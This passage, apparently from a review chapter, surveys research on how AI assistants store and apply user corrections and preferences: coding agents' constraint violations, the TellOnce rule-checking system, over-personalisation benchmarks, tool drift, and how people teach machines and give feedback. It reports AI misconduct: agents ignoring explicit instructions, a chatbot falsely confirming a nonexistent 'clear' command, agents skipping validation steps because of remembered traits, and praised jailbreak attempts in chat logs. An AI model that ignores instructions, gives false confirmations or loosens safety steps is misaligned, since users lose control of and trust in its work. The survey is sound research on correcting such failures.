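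In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected that the agent had gone wrong. The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that concerned violated constraints grew.

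The cause labels suggest that agents ignore instructions more often than they lose track of them. The model attributed 36% of episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4% to the agent losing earlier context. This evidence is weak because the first label was partly a catch-all and the model's cause labels matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. A log also can't show whether the agent disregarded a rule or had, in effect, forgotten it.

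When a session had at least one such episode, the next session on the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. Some of this difference must be due to difficult projects and demanding developers, so it doesn't measure how often corrections fail. Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the fixes visible in the logs came only after the developer pushed back, but this figure is hard to interpret because they counted an episode only if the developer had objected.

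Sometimes nobody stores the correction. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers who find a mistake either prompt the agent again or fix the code themselves, and only sometimes update the lasting instruction files. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Intervening can fix the current task without changing how the agent handles the next one. If a programmer deletes debug files by hand, for example, the agent may never receive a correction.

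### Turning a correction into a check

TellOnce, the system by Zhou and colleagues, tries to deal with all four points of failure without changing the model's weights. With "clean temporary files before finishing", it works roughly as follows:

1. **Find the lasting requirement.** A language model looks for anything in the message that should apply to later tasks. It can use the earlier conversation to work out what "them" refers to, but the rule has to rest on the user's own words. An instruction such as "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" doesn't become a lasting rule.
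2. **Set the scope and exceptions.** The rule might apply to any task that creates files, or only to one project. If the user wants to keep error logs, the system attaches this exception to the rule. If the scope is unclear, it creates no active rule.
3. **Reconcile it with older rules.** As in other memory systems, the new rule may match, revise or replace an existing one. "Leave them this time" changes nothing in storage, while "from now on, leave them" does.
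4. **Build and validate a check.** An ordinary program can check a word limit, but deciding which files are temporary takes judgement, so a language model has to do it. The system writes three to nine test cases, including a clean folder, a folder with a debug file left in it, and a task to which the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels these cases without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if the labels agree and the check gets every case right. After three failed attempts, it keeps a clear rule as plain guidance.
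5. **Apply it during the work.** The agent sees the rule at the start of the task. Before it delivers its work, the checker looks for leftover files and can send the work back, up to three times per request. If the checker can't tell which files the agent created, it returns "unknown" and lets the work through.

Zhou and colleagues compared TellOnce with other memory systems on ClawArena, where files change while agents work with them, and on travel-planning tasks from the MemoryArena benchmark. Three simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze the memories and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the percentage of requests in which the agent violated at least one preference. Of the other systems, PGMem performed best.

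| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
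| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, and it scored about the same as the other systems on the tasks themselves. The fifth column shows that the contribution of the checks varied. In travel planning, well-written rules accounted for nearly all of the reduction in violations. On ClawArena, the checks prevented another 15 to 16 violations per 100 requests. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this was slightly more than the 14 prevented by the rules as text.

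The checks may be somewhat less effective than they appear, because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran the checks during the work and scored the results. An agent that revised its work until it passed the checks was therefore also likely to score well. Zhou and colleagues also tested the simulated users on the real histories of five AI researchers. The simulation recognised 95% of the moments when the researchers had corrected an agent, but gave feedback that expressed the right preference in only 67%.

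Other evidence also favours turning the rules in an instruction file into checks that run while the agent works. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that does this. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 88.3% compliance with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

TellOnce sometimes fails to store a correction or to find it later. In separate tests, it stored 113 of 120 instructions that should have lasted and correctly left out all 48 that applied to only one task. When the number of stored rules grew from 47 to 497, the share of relevant rules it found fell from 93% to 80%, so someone who corrects an agent for years may see more old mistakes return.

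Many rules also can't have a check. Of 31 rules in another test, 19 concerned things the system couldn't reliably judge from what it observed, and only 8 of the other 12 got a check that passed all its test cases. The manager's one-page limit would be among the easiest rules to enforce. But if the system had stored it as applying to every document, the check would make the agent cut a two-page contract it might otherwise have left alone.

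## When preferences are applied where they do not belong

Suppose a supplier's faulty parts have stopped production, and the manager asks the assistant for a report that the company's lawyers can use to claim damages. The lawyers need dates, test results and every warning the supplier ignored. The assistant's memory contains "User wants one-page reports", so it delivers a single page that leaves out most of the evidence. The manager does like short reports, and the system stored and found the note correctly, but the preference doesn't suit this report.

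Over-personalisation means using information about a user where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful to the answer. It has several forms, which can overlap.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example with the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The preference has no bearing on the task, or the task needs something else | The lawyers get one page |
| Repetitive | The same preference shapes answer after answer | Every idea for a team outing involves cycling |
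| Out of date | The preference has expired | The one-page limit outlasts the boss who wanted it |
| Socially inappropriate | The preference doesn't suit the recipient, or the answer exposes something private | Jokes the manager enjoys in chat turn up in a letter to a court |

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, also count sycophancy, since models with memory tend to agree with users more.

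### How memory search selects the wrong notes

Many memory systems choose notes by their similarity to the request. An embedding model converts the request and each note into lists of numbers, $q$ and $v_m$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then calculates the cosine similarity,

$$S(q, v_m) = \frac{q \cdot v_m}{\|q\|\,\|v_m\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. It adds the $k$ notes with the highest scores to the model's input.

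*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a note admissible if it should be allowed to influence the answer. The similarity score doesn't measure admissibility. The note "User wants one-page reports" will score highly for almost any request about a report, including a request for one that needs to be longer.

A system that always takes the top $k$ notes returns $k$ notes even when none fits. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved many notes for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. Most of these notes had low similarity scores, so a minimum score could have excluded them. But for questions that only seemed to concern the user's interests, the notes from one system, MemU, had an average similarity of around 80%, so a minimum score wouldn't help.

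The model may then give the retrieved notes too much weight. Hu and colleagues measured attention, which controls how strongly each part of the input feeds into the model's next word. The notes received more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but another analysis suggests the same problem. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examines a request for a present for a cat. An irrelevant preference in the model's input made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely, and pushed the answer towards a party.

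### Irrelevant and repetitive answers

OP-Bench has 1,700 questions for 20 users, whose histories come from an existing set of long conversations. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, such as a question about web protocols from someone who usually talks about cooking. "Baiting" questions sound related to the user but aren't. A third group has different questions about the same interest, to test whether the answers become repetitive. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100.

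| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 |

A model without memory has no notes to misuse, so its near-perfect scores in the first two columns are expected. Among the memory systems, MemU and MemOS, which summarise the user's history and build a profile of the user, did worse than simple retrieval of past text. Across all the models tested, adding memory lowered the overall score, which includes sycophancy, by 26% to 61%.

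The repetition results are harder to interpret. The score is one minus the average similarity between a model's answers, so it falls whenever answers are similar, even if the user would want them to be. With two Qwen models, simple retrieval produced the most repetitive answers, the reverse of the pattern in the table. The questions are synthetic and the models are now old.

### Whether models can tell when a preference applies

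Feng, Gan and colleagues tested this judgement with a benchmark called RPEval. Each of its 953 basic test cases pairs a preference with a request. The model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions ("support"), or let it determine the answer ("dominate"). For example, someone who likes music with a strong beat probably doesn't want it when asking for something to fall asleep to. The table shows how often people and models chose the right label.

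| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models were bad at judging whether preferences applied, even though they were instructed to check each one. When several preferences were shown, people judged all of them correctly for 73% of requests, while the models did so for 2% to 6%.

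Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Although GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, did worst of all.

Newer models have similar trouble when they write answers. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request stay the same but the circumstances change. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can pay for hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but has only enough credit for the self-serve urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 recommended hand-poured coffee in the first situation, and in the second it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

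The eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and wrote suitable answers to both in only 4% to 18%. They usually did much better when choosing from four prepared replies. Claude Opus 5 chose suitable replies in both situations in 66% of pairs, but wrote suitable answers to both in only 9%. The two tests use different scoring rules, but seeing a prepared reply that departs from the preference may also remind the model that it can set the preference aside.

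These results may be somewhat harsh because even implicit reliance on a preference counted as using it. A person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice to wait.

The socially inappropriate form should be easier to recognise. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models the style preferences of ten invented users, then asked for formal messages to recipients such as tax officials and lenders. Human annotators decided which preferences suited each message. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the unsuitable preferences and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. One model explained a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian, and another signed a message to an insurance agent "Rambo".

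### Private facts and expired interests

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested restraint over much longer histories. Its 200 synthetic users are based on anonymised social media activity pooled from real people. GPT-5.5 turned this activity into complete digital lives, with posts, chats and calendars, and added sensitive events such as divorces and illnesses.

Five tests measure over-personalisation. The assistant should answer general questions without bringing in the user's interests, keep sensitive events out of unrelated answers, and respect requests not to personalise. It should also vary its recommendations and its chat answers after using the same interest several times. The table compares models that read the whole history with models that read a short memory they had written themselves.

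| Test | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, own memory | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, own memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Sensitive events | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Requests not to personalise | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 |
| Repetitive recommendations | 76.0 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 |
| Repetitive chat answers | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

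Higher scores mean more restraint. A written memory helped Gemini on every test but made GPT-5.5 worse on four of the five. In the sensitive-events test, Gemini leaked private information in 37% of its answers when it had the full history and 6.5% when it used its own memory.

Gemini's greater restraint seems to come from how it uses the notes it reads, not from writing more discreet ones. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the two models' memories, both models showed more restraint with the notes GPT-5.5 had written. They suggest that GPT-5.5 treats a written profile as material that is safe to reuse, while Gemini treats it more as background.

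A separate test checked whether models stopped using a user's short-term interests after those interests had expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 26% of cases when it used its own written memory and in 51% when it used Mem0. Some answers still centred on shipping a car or planning a cruise after the user had moved on. Mem0 stores dated facts but retrieves them by similarity, and an old fact about cruises is just as similar to a question about holidays as a new one.

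### Personal traits in tool settings

Users can see an unwanted preference in a written answer, but they may miss it when an agent that operates software applies it to a setting. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) defines tool drift as a change for the worse in settings that matter for performance, safety, security or compliance, caused by memories with no legitimate bearing on the request. For instance, an agent that remembers that a user is impatient might skip the validation step when it updates a company's software.

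Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested several memory systems on tasks from that work. The table shows how often the agents' settings differed too much from what the task required.

| Model | No memory | Mem0 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 28.6% | 45.7% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6% | 82.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.7% | 97.1% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 91.4% | 77.1% |

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers. Memory made every model in the table worse, but the agents often chose poor settings even without memory, so the notes don't explain all the failures. The percentages are all multiples of 1/35, so each is probably based on only 35 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report no results with neutral notes, which *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* uses as a control, so some of the increase in failures could come from having any extra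 text in the input.

### What people thought of answers based on their own memories

Simulated users can't tell researchers whether they mind having their preferences applied where they don't belong. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers had 87 people judge answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The participants built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and added recent events from their lives. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with nine retrieved notes and once without. The participants compared the two answers, and the researchers kept 821 of their judgments.

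| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without memory | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People liked answers less as personalisation increased, and even under the most cautious instruction, they preferred answers that used memory only slightly more often than answers that didn't. These results are averages across models, which differed widely. Under the middle instruction, people preferred memory-based answers from Claude by 48% to 37% and from GPT-5.2 by 44% to 35%, but they preferred Gemini's answers without memory by 60% to 31%.

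These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers selected the 15 questions out of each person's 100 for which memory had changed the answer most. People's choices were also unstable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

Automatic judges chose the memory-based answer much more often than people did. On the 291 comparisons in which people had a strong preference, they chose it 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, with access to the same notes, chose it 67% of the time, and Skywork, a model trained to score answers, chose it 81% of the time. GPT-5.2's choices matched the participants' in 58% of cases, barely better than the 55% it would have matched by always choosing the answer without memory.

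This is a serious problem for benchmarks that use a model to judge which answer is better. A developer who tunes an assistant to such a benchmark could raise its score while making its answers less welcome. The "Act" test in *Know It, Act on It* also used a model to compare answers, so it runs the same risk.

Model judges are more reliable on narrower questions. In BenchPreS, the judge only had to detect whether a message reflected a preference, and it agreed with human annotators 89% of the time. But in these benchmarks, someone other than the user always decides whether the preference belonged there. A benchmark can also err in the other direction, by penalising personal touches the user would have liked.

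### What the remedies gained

The simplest remedy is to filter the notes before the model sees them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimum similarity score with grouping the notes under headings such as "health" and "employment", a rough way of stating their scope. The study measured how often notes from one area of life leaked into another and how often models failed to use notes that would have helped.

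| Presentation of notes | Leaked into another area | Failed to use helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Only notes above a similarity score of 0.5 | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| Fixed headings | about 50% | 24.4% |
| Headings that a model could add to | about 47% | 20.7% |

The filter stopped more than half of the leaks but also removed most of the useful personalisation. Headings stopped far fewer leaks, though the flexible version avoided that loss of personalisation. They wouldn't stop the one-page rule from being applied to the lawyers' report, since both belong under "employment". A narrower scope, like those TellOnce attaches to its rules, could help if the system had recorded that the rule was for quarterly reports.

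Hu and colleagues tried five ways of processing retrieved notes, such as condensing them or asking the model to assess their relevance. The stronger methods improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but lowered scores on a test of useful memory by up to 8.5%. Checking relevance can't solve the whole problem. In PairPref, one such check rated the preference relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs, which was right in a sense, because a preference about coffee is relevant to a question about coffee.

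Zhang and colleagues' filter, MemGate, learns which notes to pass to the model. It compares each note's embedding with the request's, reduces the values that make the note look misleadingly similar, and ranks the notes again using the adjusted embeddings. With GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, MemGate cut leaks between areas of life from 27.0% to 3.5% and slightly improved the score on a test of useful memory, but tool drift fell only from 62.9% to 54.3%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, tool drift fell from 77–91% to 26–29%, close to the level without memory. The model still receives the full text of any note that passes the filter and can misapply it.

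Telling the model to be selective is easy, but the results vary widely. In BenchPreS, an instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences cut Gemini 3 Pro's misuse from 86% to 13%, while its use of suitable ones fell by only four points. In PairPref, GPT-6 Astra used the preference both times in 71% of pairs, and a stricter instruction reduced that share to 54%. Models can probably already recognize that jokes don't belong in a letter to a court, so a reminder is enough, but working out what a nearly empty payment card means for a coffee order takes more inference.

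RP-Reasoner, the method that Feng, Gan and colleagues propose, has the model infer what the user wants from how they phrased the request. For each possible intention $i$, it considers

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P_{\text{user}}(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m),$$

where $q$ is now the request itself and $m$ is the memory. The first factor on the right is the chance that the user would have phrased the request this way if they had intended $i$. A manager who wanted one page would hardly have asked for every warning the supplier ignored. The second is how plausible the intention is given the memory alone. Since the model can't calculate either probability exactly, it ranks the intentions on each factor and chooses the one with the best combined rank.

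On RPEval, this raised the share of preferences the models handled correctly from 40% to 52%. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the share rose from 55% to 83%. Simply reminding the models to check whether each preference applied lowered the share to 24% on the same failures.

Training on users' own judgments addresses the disagreement between people and automatic judges. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to identify features that might explain people's choices, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about them, and fitted a simple statistical model to weight these features. The fitted model predicted the strong preferences of people whose judgments it wasn't trained on with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a judge. Without the features about memory, its accuracy was 67.0%.

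The researchers haven't yet used these predictions to train an assistant. The two features with the most weight were the number of headings and the length of the answer, and both raised an answer's score. An assistant trained to maximise this score might learn to write longer answers with more headings, which the manager doesn't want in a quarterly report.

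## Mistakes people make when they teach

The lawyers' report came out too short partly because the manager never said which reports the one-page rule covered. People who teach in good faith often leave out such limits because they don't know what the system will do with the lesson. Researchers noticed similar habits when assistants could barely hold a conversation and people usually taught machines by giving them examples.

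### Lessons from image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), Hong, Lee and colleagues had 100 online workers teach one to tell apart three objects of the same kind, such as three bottles. Each person took 30 photos of each object with a phone, tested the classifier with 15 more, then retrained it from scratch and tested it again. The instructions asked for a classifier that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and promised a bonus for success.

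Most participants understood that variety matters and photographed their objects from different distances and angles or in different places and light. A few thought consistency meant taking almost the same photo every time. Others varied their photos of one object but not of another.

Repetition is a natural way to teach because it works on people, but it adds little when the examples used to train an image classifier are nearly identical. *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2021) describes workshops with 14 children aged 7 to 13. One girl described teaching her baby cousin to say "eat", which she had to repeat "a LOT". The children then trained Google's Teachable Machine to recognise origami shapes. The tool turns each picture into a list of numbers and gives a new picture the label of the training pictures with the closest numbers. Thirty nearly identical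 photos produce nearly identical lists, so the last 29 provide almost no new information.

According to Dwivedi and colleagues, earlier studies found that adults tend to choose clear, typical examples and only sometimes include borderline ones. Adults also assumed that classifiers could reason. A classifier shown a cereal box on a kitchen table may learn to recognise the table, which a person would know is irrelevant.

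The online workers rarely discovered such problems, because their test photos varied little and included few difficult cases. Most used the same approach on their second attempt, even though they had a reasonable idea of what mattered.

### What still applies to assistants that reason

Expecting a machine to reason is no longer a mistake in itself. If the manager explains that the boss reads quarterly reports on the train, a language model can infer that a contract doesn't need the one-page limit, whereas an image classifier could not have used that explanation. But the model can reason only from its training and its input. If the memory system stores "User wants one-page reports" without the reason, a later chat starts without it, and the manager may wrongly assume that the assistant still has it.

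Repeating a request has also become more useful. When the manager asks for one page three quarters in a row, the system has better evidence that the preference is lasting, but still no evidence about whether it applies to other documents.

People show almost the same preference for typical examples and easy tests when they teach AI assistants. A manager who teaches a rule using one quarterly report will probably check it on the next, which can't reveal that the stored rule is too broad. Asking for a board report or a two-page contract would be a better test.

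### What users believe about memory

Users may also misjudge where a lesson goes. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, August 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese users, aged 19 to 27 and mostly highly educated. The interviews centred on ChatGPT's memory and revealed four kinds of belief.

| Belief | What users did or expected | What they could get wrong |
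|---|---|---|
| Memory lasts only as long as the chat | Opened a new chat to escape a bad instruction | A saved instruction follows them into the new chat |
| Chats are added to the model's training data | Worried that private material would become part of the model | Memory is separate from training, though a company may also train on chats |
| The system summarises chats and picks out what to keep | Expected to be able to tell it to remember something | This is close to the truth, but the summary may be wrong |
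| No clear idea | One turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it | Mistakes stay in memory unseen |

Only the first belief is clearly linked to a teaching habit. The study also describes people withholding unpublished research and personal details, but doesn't show which belief led them to do this.

Opening a new chat is sometimes the right way to get rid of an old requirement. One participant complained that the assistant kept changing code to fit the first requirement, and had to "start a completely new environment". This works if the requirement exists only in the old conversation. If the system has saved it, it can return in the new chat with nothing on the screen to explain why. A user who thinks the new chat has cleared the requirement has no reason to tell the assistant that it no longer applies, so the saved memory goes uncorrected.

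ChatGPT gave users little help in finding this out. One participant pointed out that it showed when it had updated a memory but not which memories it used in an answer. The study doesn't report how many people held each belief, and OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT's memory works, so it is unclear how common these mistakes are now.

Programmers have made the opposite mistake, relying on a memory that didn't exist. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (October 2025, since expanded), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues examined conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of chats with a free chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI models but couldn't remember earlier chats, open web pages or run code. Language models screened 11,429 conversations involving Python, and the researchers reviewed 754 that the models had flagged.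 In 450 of these, the user seemed to assume an ability the chatbot lacked.

| What the user seemed to assume | Conversations | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| It can open web pages | 221 | Gave it links to read or learn from |
| It can run code | 84 | Asked it to test a program |
| It remembers earlier chats | 8 | Asked it to continue or recall previous work |
| It has a command for clearing the chat | 5 | Typed "clear" or something similar |

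Some of these users were trying to teach. One listed pages of documentation and told the chatbot to "read these links carefully and learn from them". Another wrote "clear" after fixing a bug, and the chatbot replied "Understood!", although the command did nothing. The chatbot did not explain in any of the five cases that there was no such command. All five users carried on, usually with a new task, and some may have thought the earlier instructions were gone.

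People seem to have learned some of the chatbot's limits faster than others. O'Brien and colleagues, who treated each internet address as one user, found that 18% of those who expected the chatbot to read web pages did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for a picture or other non-text output asked again in another conversation. A missing picture is obvious, but a chatbot that can't open a page can still write a plausible summary of it, and this one sometimes did. The researchers caution that people who didn't get their picture may simply have stopped using the chatbot.

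A log can't prove what someone believed, since people sometimes make impossible requests just to see what happens. Many current assistants can also browse, run code and remember, so these particular mistakes are largely out of date. False confirmations can still mislead users, because a model can reply "Got it, one page from now on" when the system has stored nothing.

### Why reactions in conversation are weak evidence

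Users who aren't trying to teach still react to answers, and developers would like to learn from those reactions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried this in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using WildChat and LMSYS, the latter a collection of chats from a site where people compare models.

Even the amount of feedback in such logs is uncertain. *Feedback by Design* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in 3.89% of them. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. The samples differ, and Liu and colleagues define feedback broadly, including rephrased requests and requests for something missing, such as an axis label on a chart. A user who asks for a label may be dissatisfied with the chart, or may have thought of the label only after seeing it.

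Finding the feedback automatically is also hard. Given whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise can mislead in a different way. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to do something it was trained to refuse. Users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A system that treated "great job" as a sign of quality would learn from these cases to comply with such requests.

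To test whether complaints could improve a model, Liu and colleagues collected requests where the user had reacted negatively to the first answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to each, using either the request alone or the request, the first answer and the user's follow-up. The researchers trained two small, older models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new answers. They tested these models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short sets of questions written by people, and WildBench, which uses longer, harder requests from real users.

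| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, without follow-up | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, with follow-up | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, without follow-up | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, with follow-up | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

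Using the follow-ups helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions but hurt in all four on harder questions. Vicuna even fell below its original WildBench score. Mistral still improved greatly overall, but that was because it was learning from a much stronger model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Suppose the manager asks for a summary and, after reading it, says "add the regional figures". Training the model to include those figures in its first answer teaches it to guess at something the manager hadn't asked for. Even if the guess suits this manager, it may be wrong for the next person who wants a summary.

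A simpler method rewarded answers that drew praise and penalised those that drew complaints. It left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score to between 21 and 24.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a more precise way to use a complaint. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user objects that the answer should have been a single word. For each token of the original answer, the method compares two probabilities. The first, $p$, is the probability the model gives the token when it sees only the request and the answer up to that point. The second, $p'$, is the probability it gives the same token when it also sees the user's objection. The method then calculates

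$$\log \frac{p'}{p}.$$

A negative value means that the objection makes the token less likely. The unwanted explanation should therefore get negative values and "yes" should not, so training can discourage only the explanation. This helps to locate a mistake within an answer, but it doesn't show whether the user wants one-word answers next week.

Both methods train a model on many people's reactions. Learning from one person is easier in some ways, because the same wishes come up again and the assistant can compare that person's reactions over time, but it still has to tell lasting preferences from passing ones.

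### When people stop teaching

Users often give the assistant no feedback to learn from. *Feedback by Design* interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work. When a request failed, many of the experienced users first repeated or reworded it, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Others started a new chat, switched to another assistant or fixed the answer themselves. One gave up if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another if a task wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

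Participants had other reasons besides tiredness. Several knew that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why, and one held back because they were still learning about the subject from the assistant's response. Their comments also rarely covered how the assistant should work in future. "Shorten this" is enough to finish the job, so the manager has little reason to add "and do the same every quarter, except for the board".

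Some people also dislike criticising a chatbot. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a field study by Xu, Jones and colleagues (2025) in which people used a chatbot for several weeks to work on their New Year's resolutions. Reluctance to criticise the chatbot and privacy concerns limited how much people shared and corrected. Those who told it more about their circumstances received more specific and relevant suggestions. Inaccurate suggestions discouraged some people from continuing.

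A poor suggestion can lead the user to say less, which makes the next suggestion worse. Over the weeks, the participants also came to want fewer ideas about what to do and more help with planning, tracking and motivation. An assistant could easily miss such a change if its user had stopped explaining things. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that an assistant may need repeated successes to earn a user's openness and may lose it through one serious failure, but nobody has yet established whether this happens.

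Not all users are reluctant to object. The programmers in SWE-chat did so in almost half of their turns, perhaps because a broken program is harder to ignore than a bland suggestion about exercise. When a user is silent, the assistant may not be able to tell whether they are satisfied or have given up. If the manager stops complaining and rewrites each report in another program, a system that counts silence as approval will reinforce the wrong rule.

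### Which interface changes help

The best evidence about interfaces comes from the second study in *Feedback by Design*, in which 20 people each did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a modified version called FeedbackGPT. The underlying model had no extra training. FeedbackGPT's interface let people highlight a passage and comment on it, undo changes, compare versions side by side and ask for an explanation of the model's answer. If they had trouble expressing a complaint, they could open a panel and answer questions from the model about it. They could also get advice on a message before sending it.

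| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the result (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Feeling of productivity (out of 5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |

The differences in the first two rows and in length were statistically significant. Participants worked harder but were not noticeably happier with the result. They still wrote vague requests such as "Need one more version", and nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback remained on them.

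Participants tested all the features together, so the study can't show which ones mattered. In interviews, people most often credited the comments attached to passages, which is plausible because the highlight shows where the problem is. For the same reason, some of the gain in specific feedback may be built into the design. The study measured how well people gave feedback during a single task, not whether an assistant would store better preferences as a result or make fewer mistakes a week later.

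The evidence from the children's workshops is weaker, because there was no comparison group. Teachable Machine displayed a confidence score for each category, and the children used these scores to judge when a classification was uncertain. They also tested each other's classifiers, which led them to notice and discuss patterns. A manager can't easily lend a colleague an assistant full of personal memories, but could test a rule on one of the colleague's documents, which is more likely than the manager's own to be a case the manager hadn't thought of.

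Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to control what the assistant saved, and one wanted a warning when a new memory conflicted with an old one. The researchers propose holding each new memory as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. The manager would then see the note "User wants one-page reports" and could add "quarterly" before approving it. The researchers didn't build or test this, and a manager who has to approve every note may soon start clicking "accept" without reading.

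## When a user's errors and prejudices are learned as preferences

Clear feedback can still teach an assistant the wrong thing. The manager may word a rule well and test it on several documents, but if the rule comes from haste, habit or prejudice, the assistant will store it as the manager's preference.

Suppose the assistant offers a manager two drafts of a weekly staff update, one formal and one chatty. It always puts the formal draft first, and the manager picks it 80% of the time. The manager may prefer formal updates, or may just be busy on Fridays and take whichever draft comes first.

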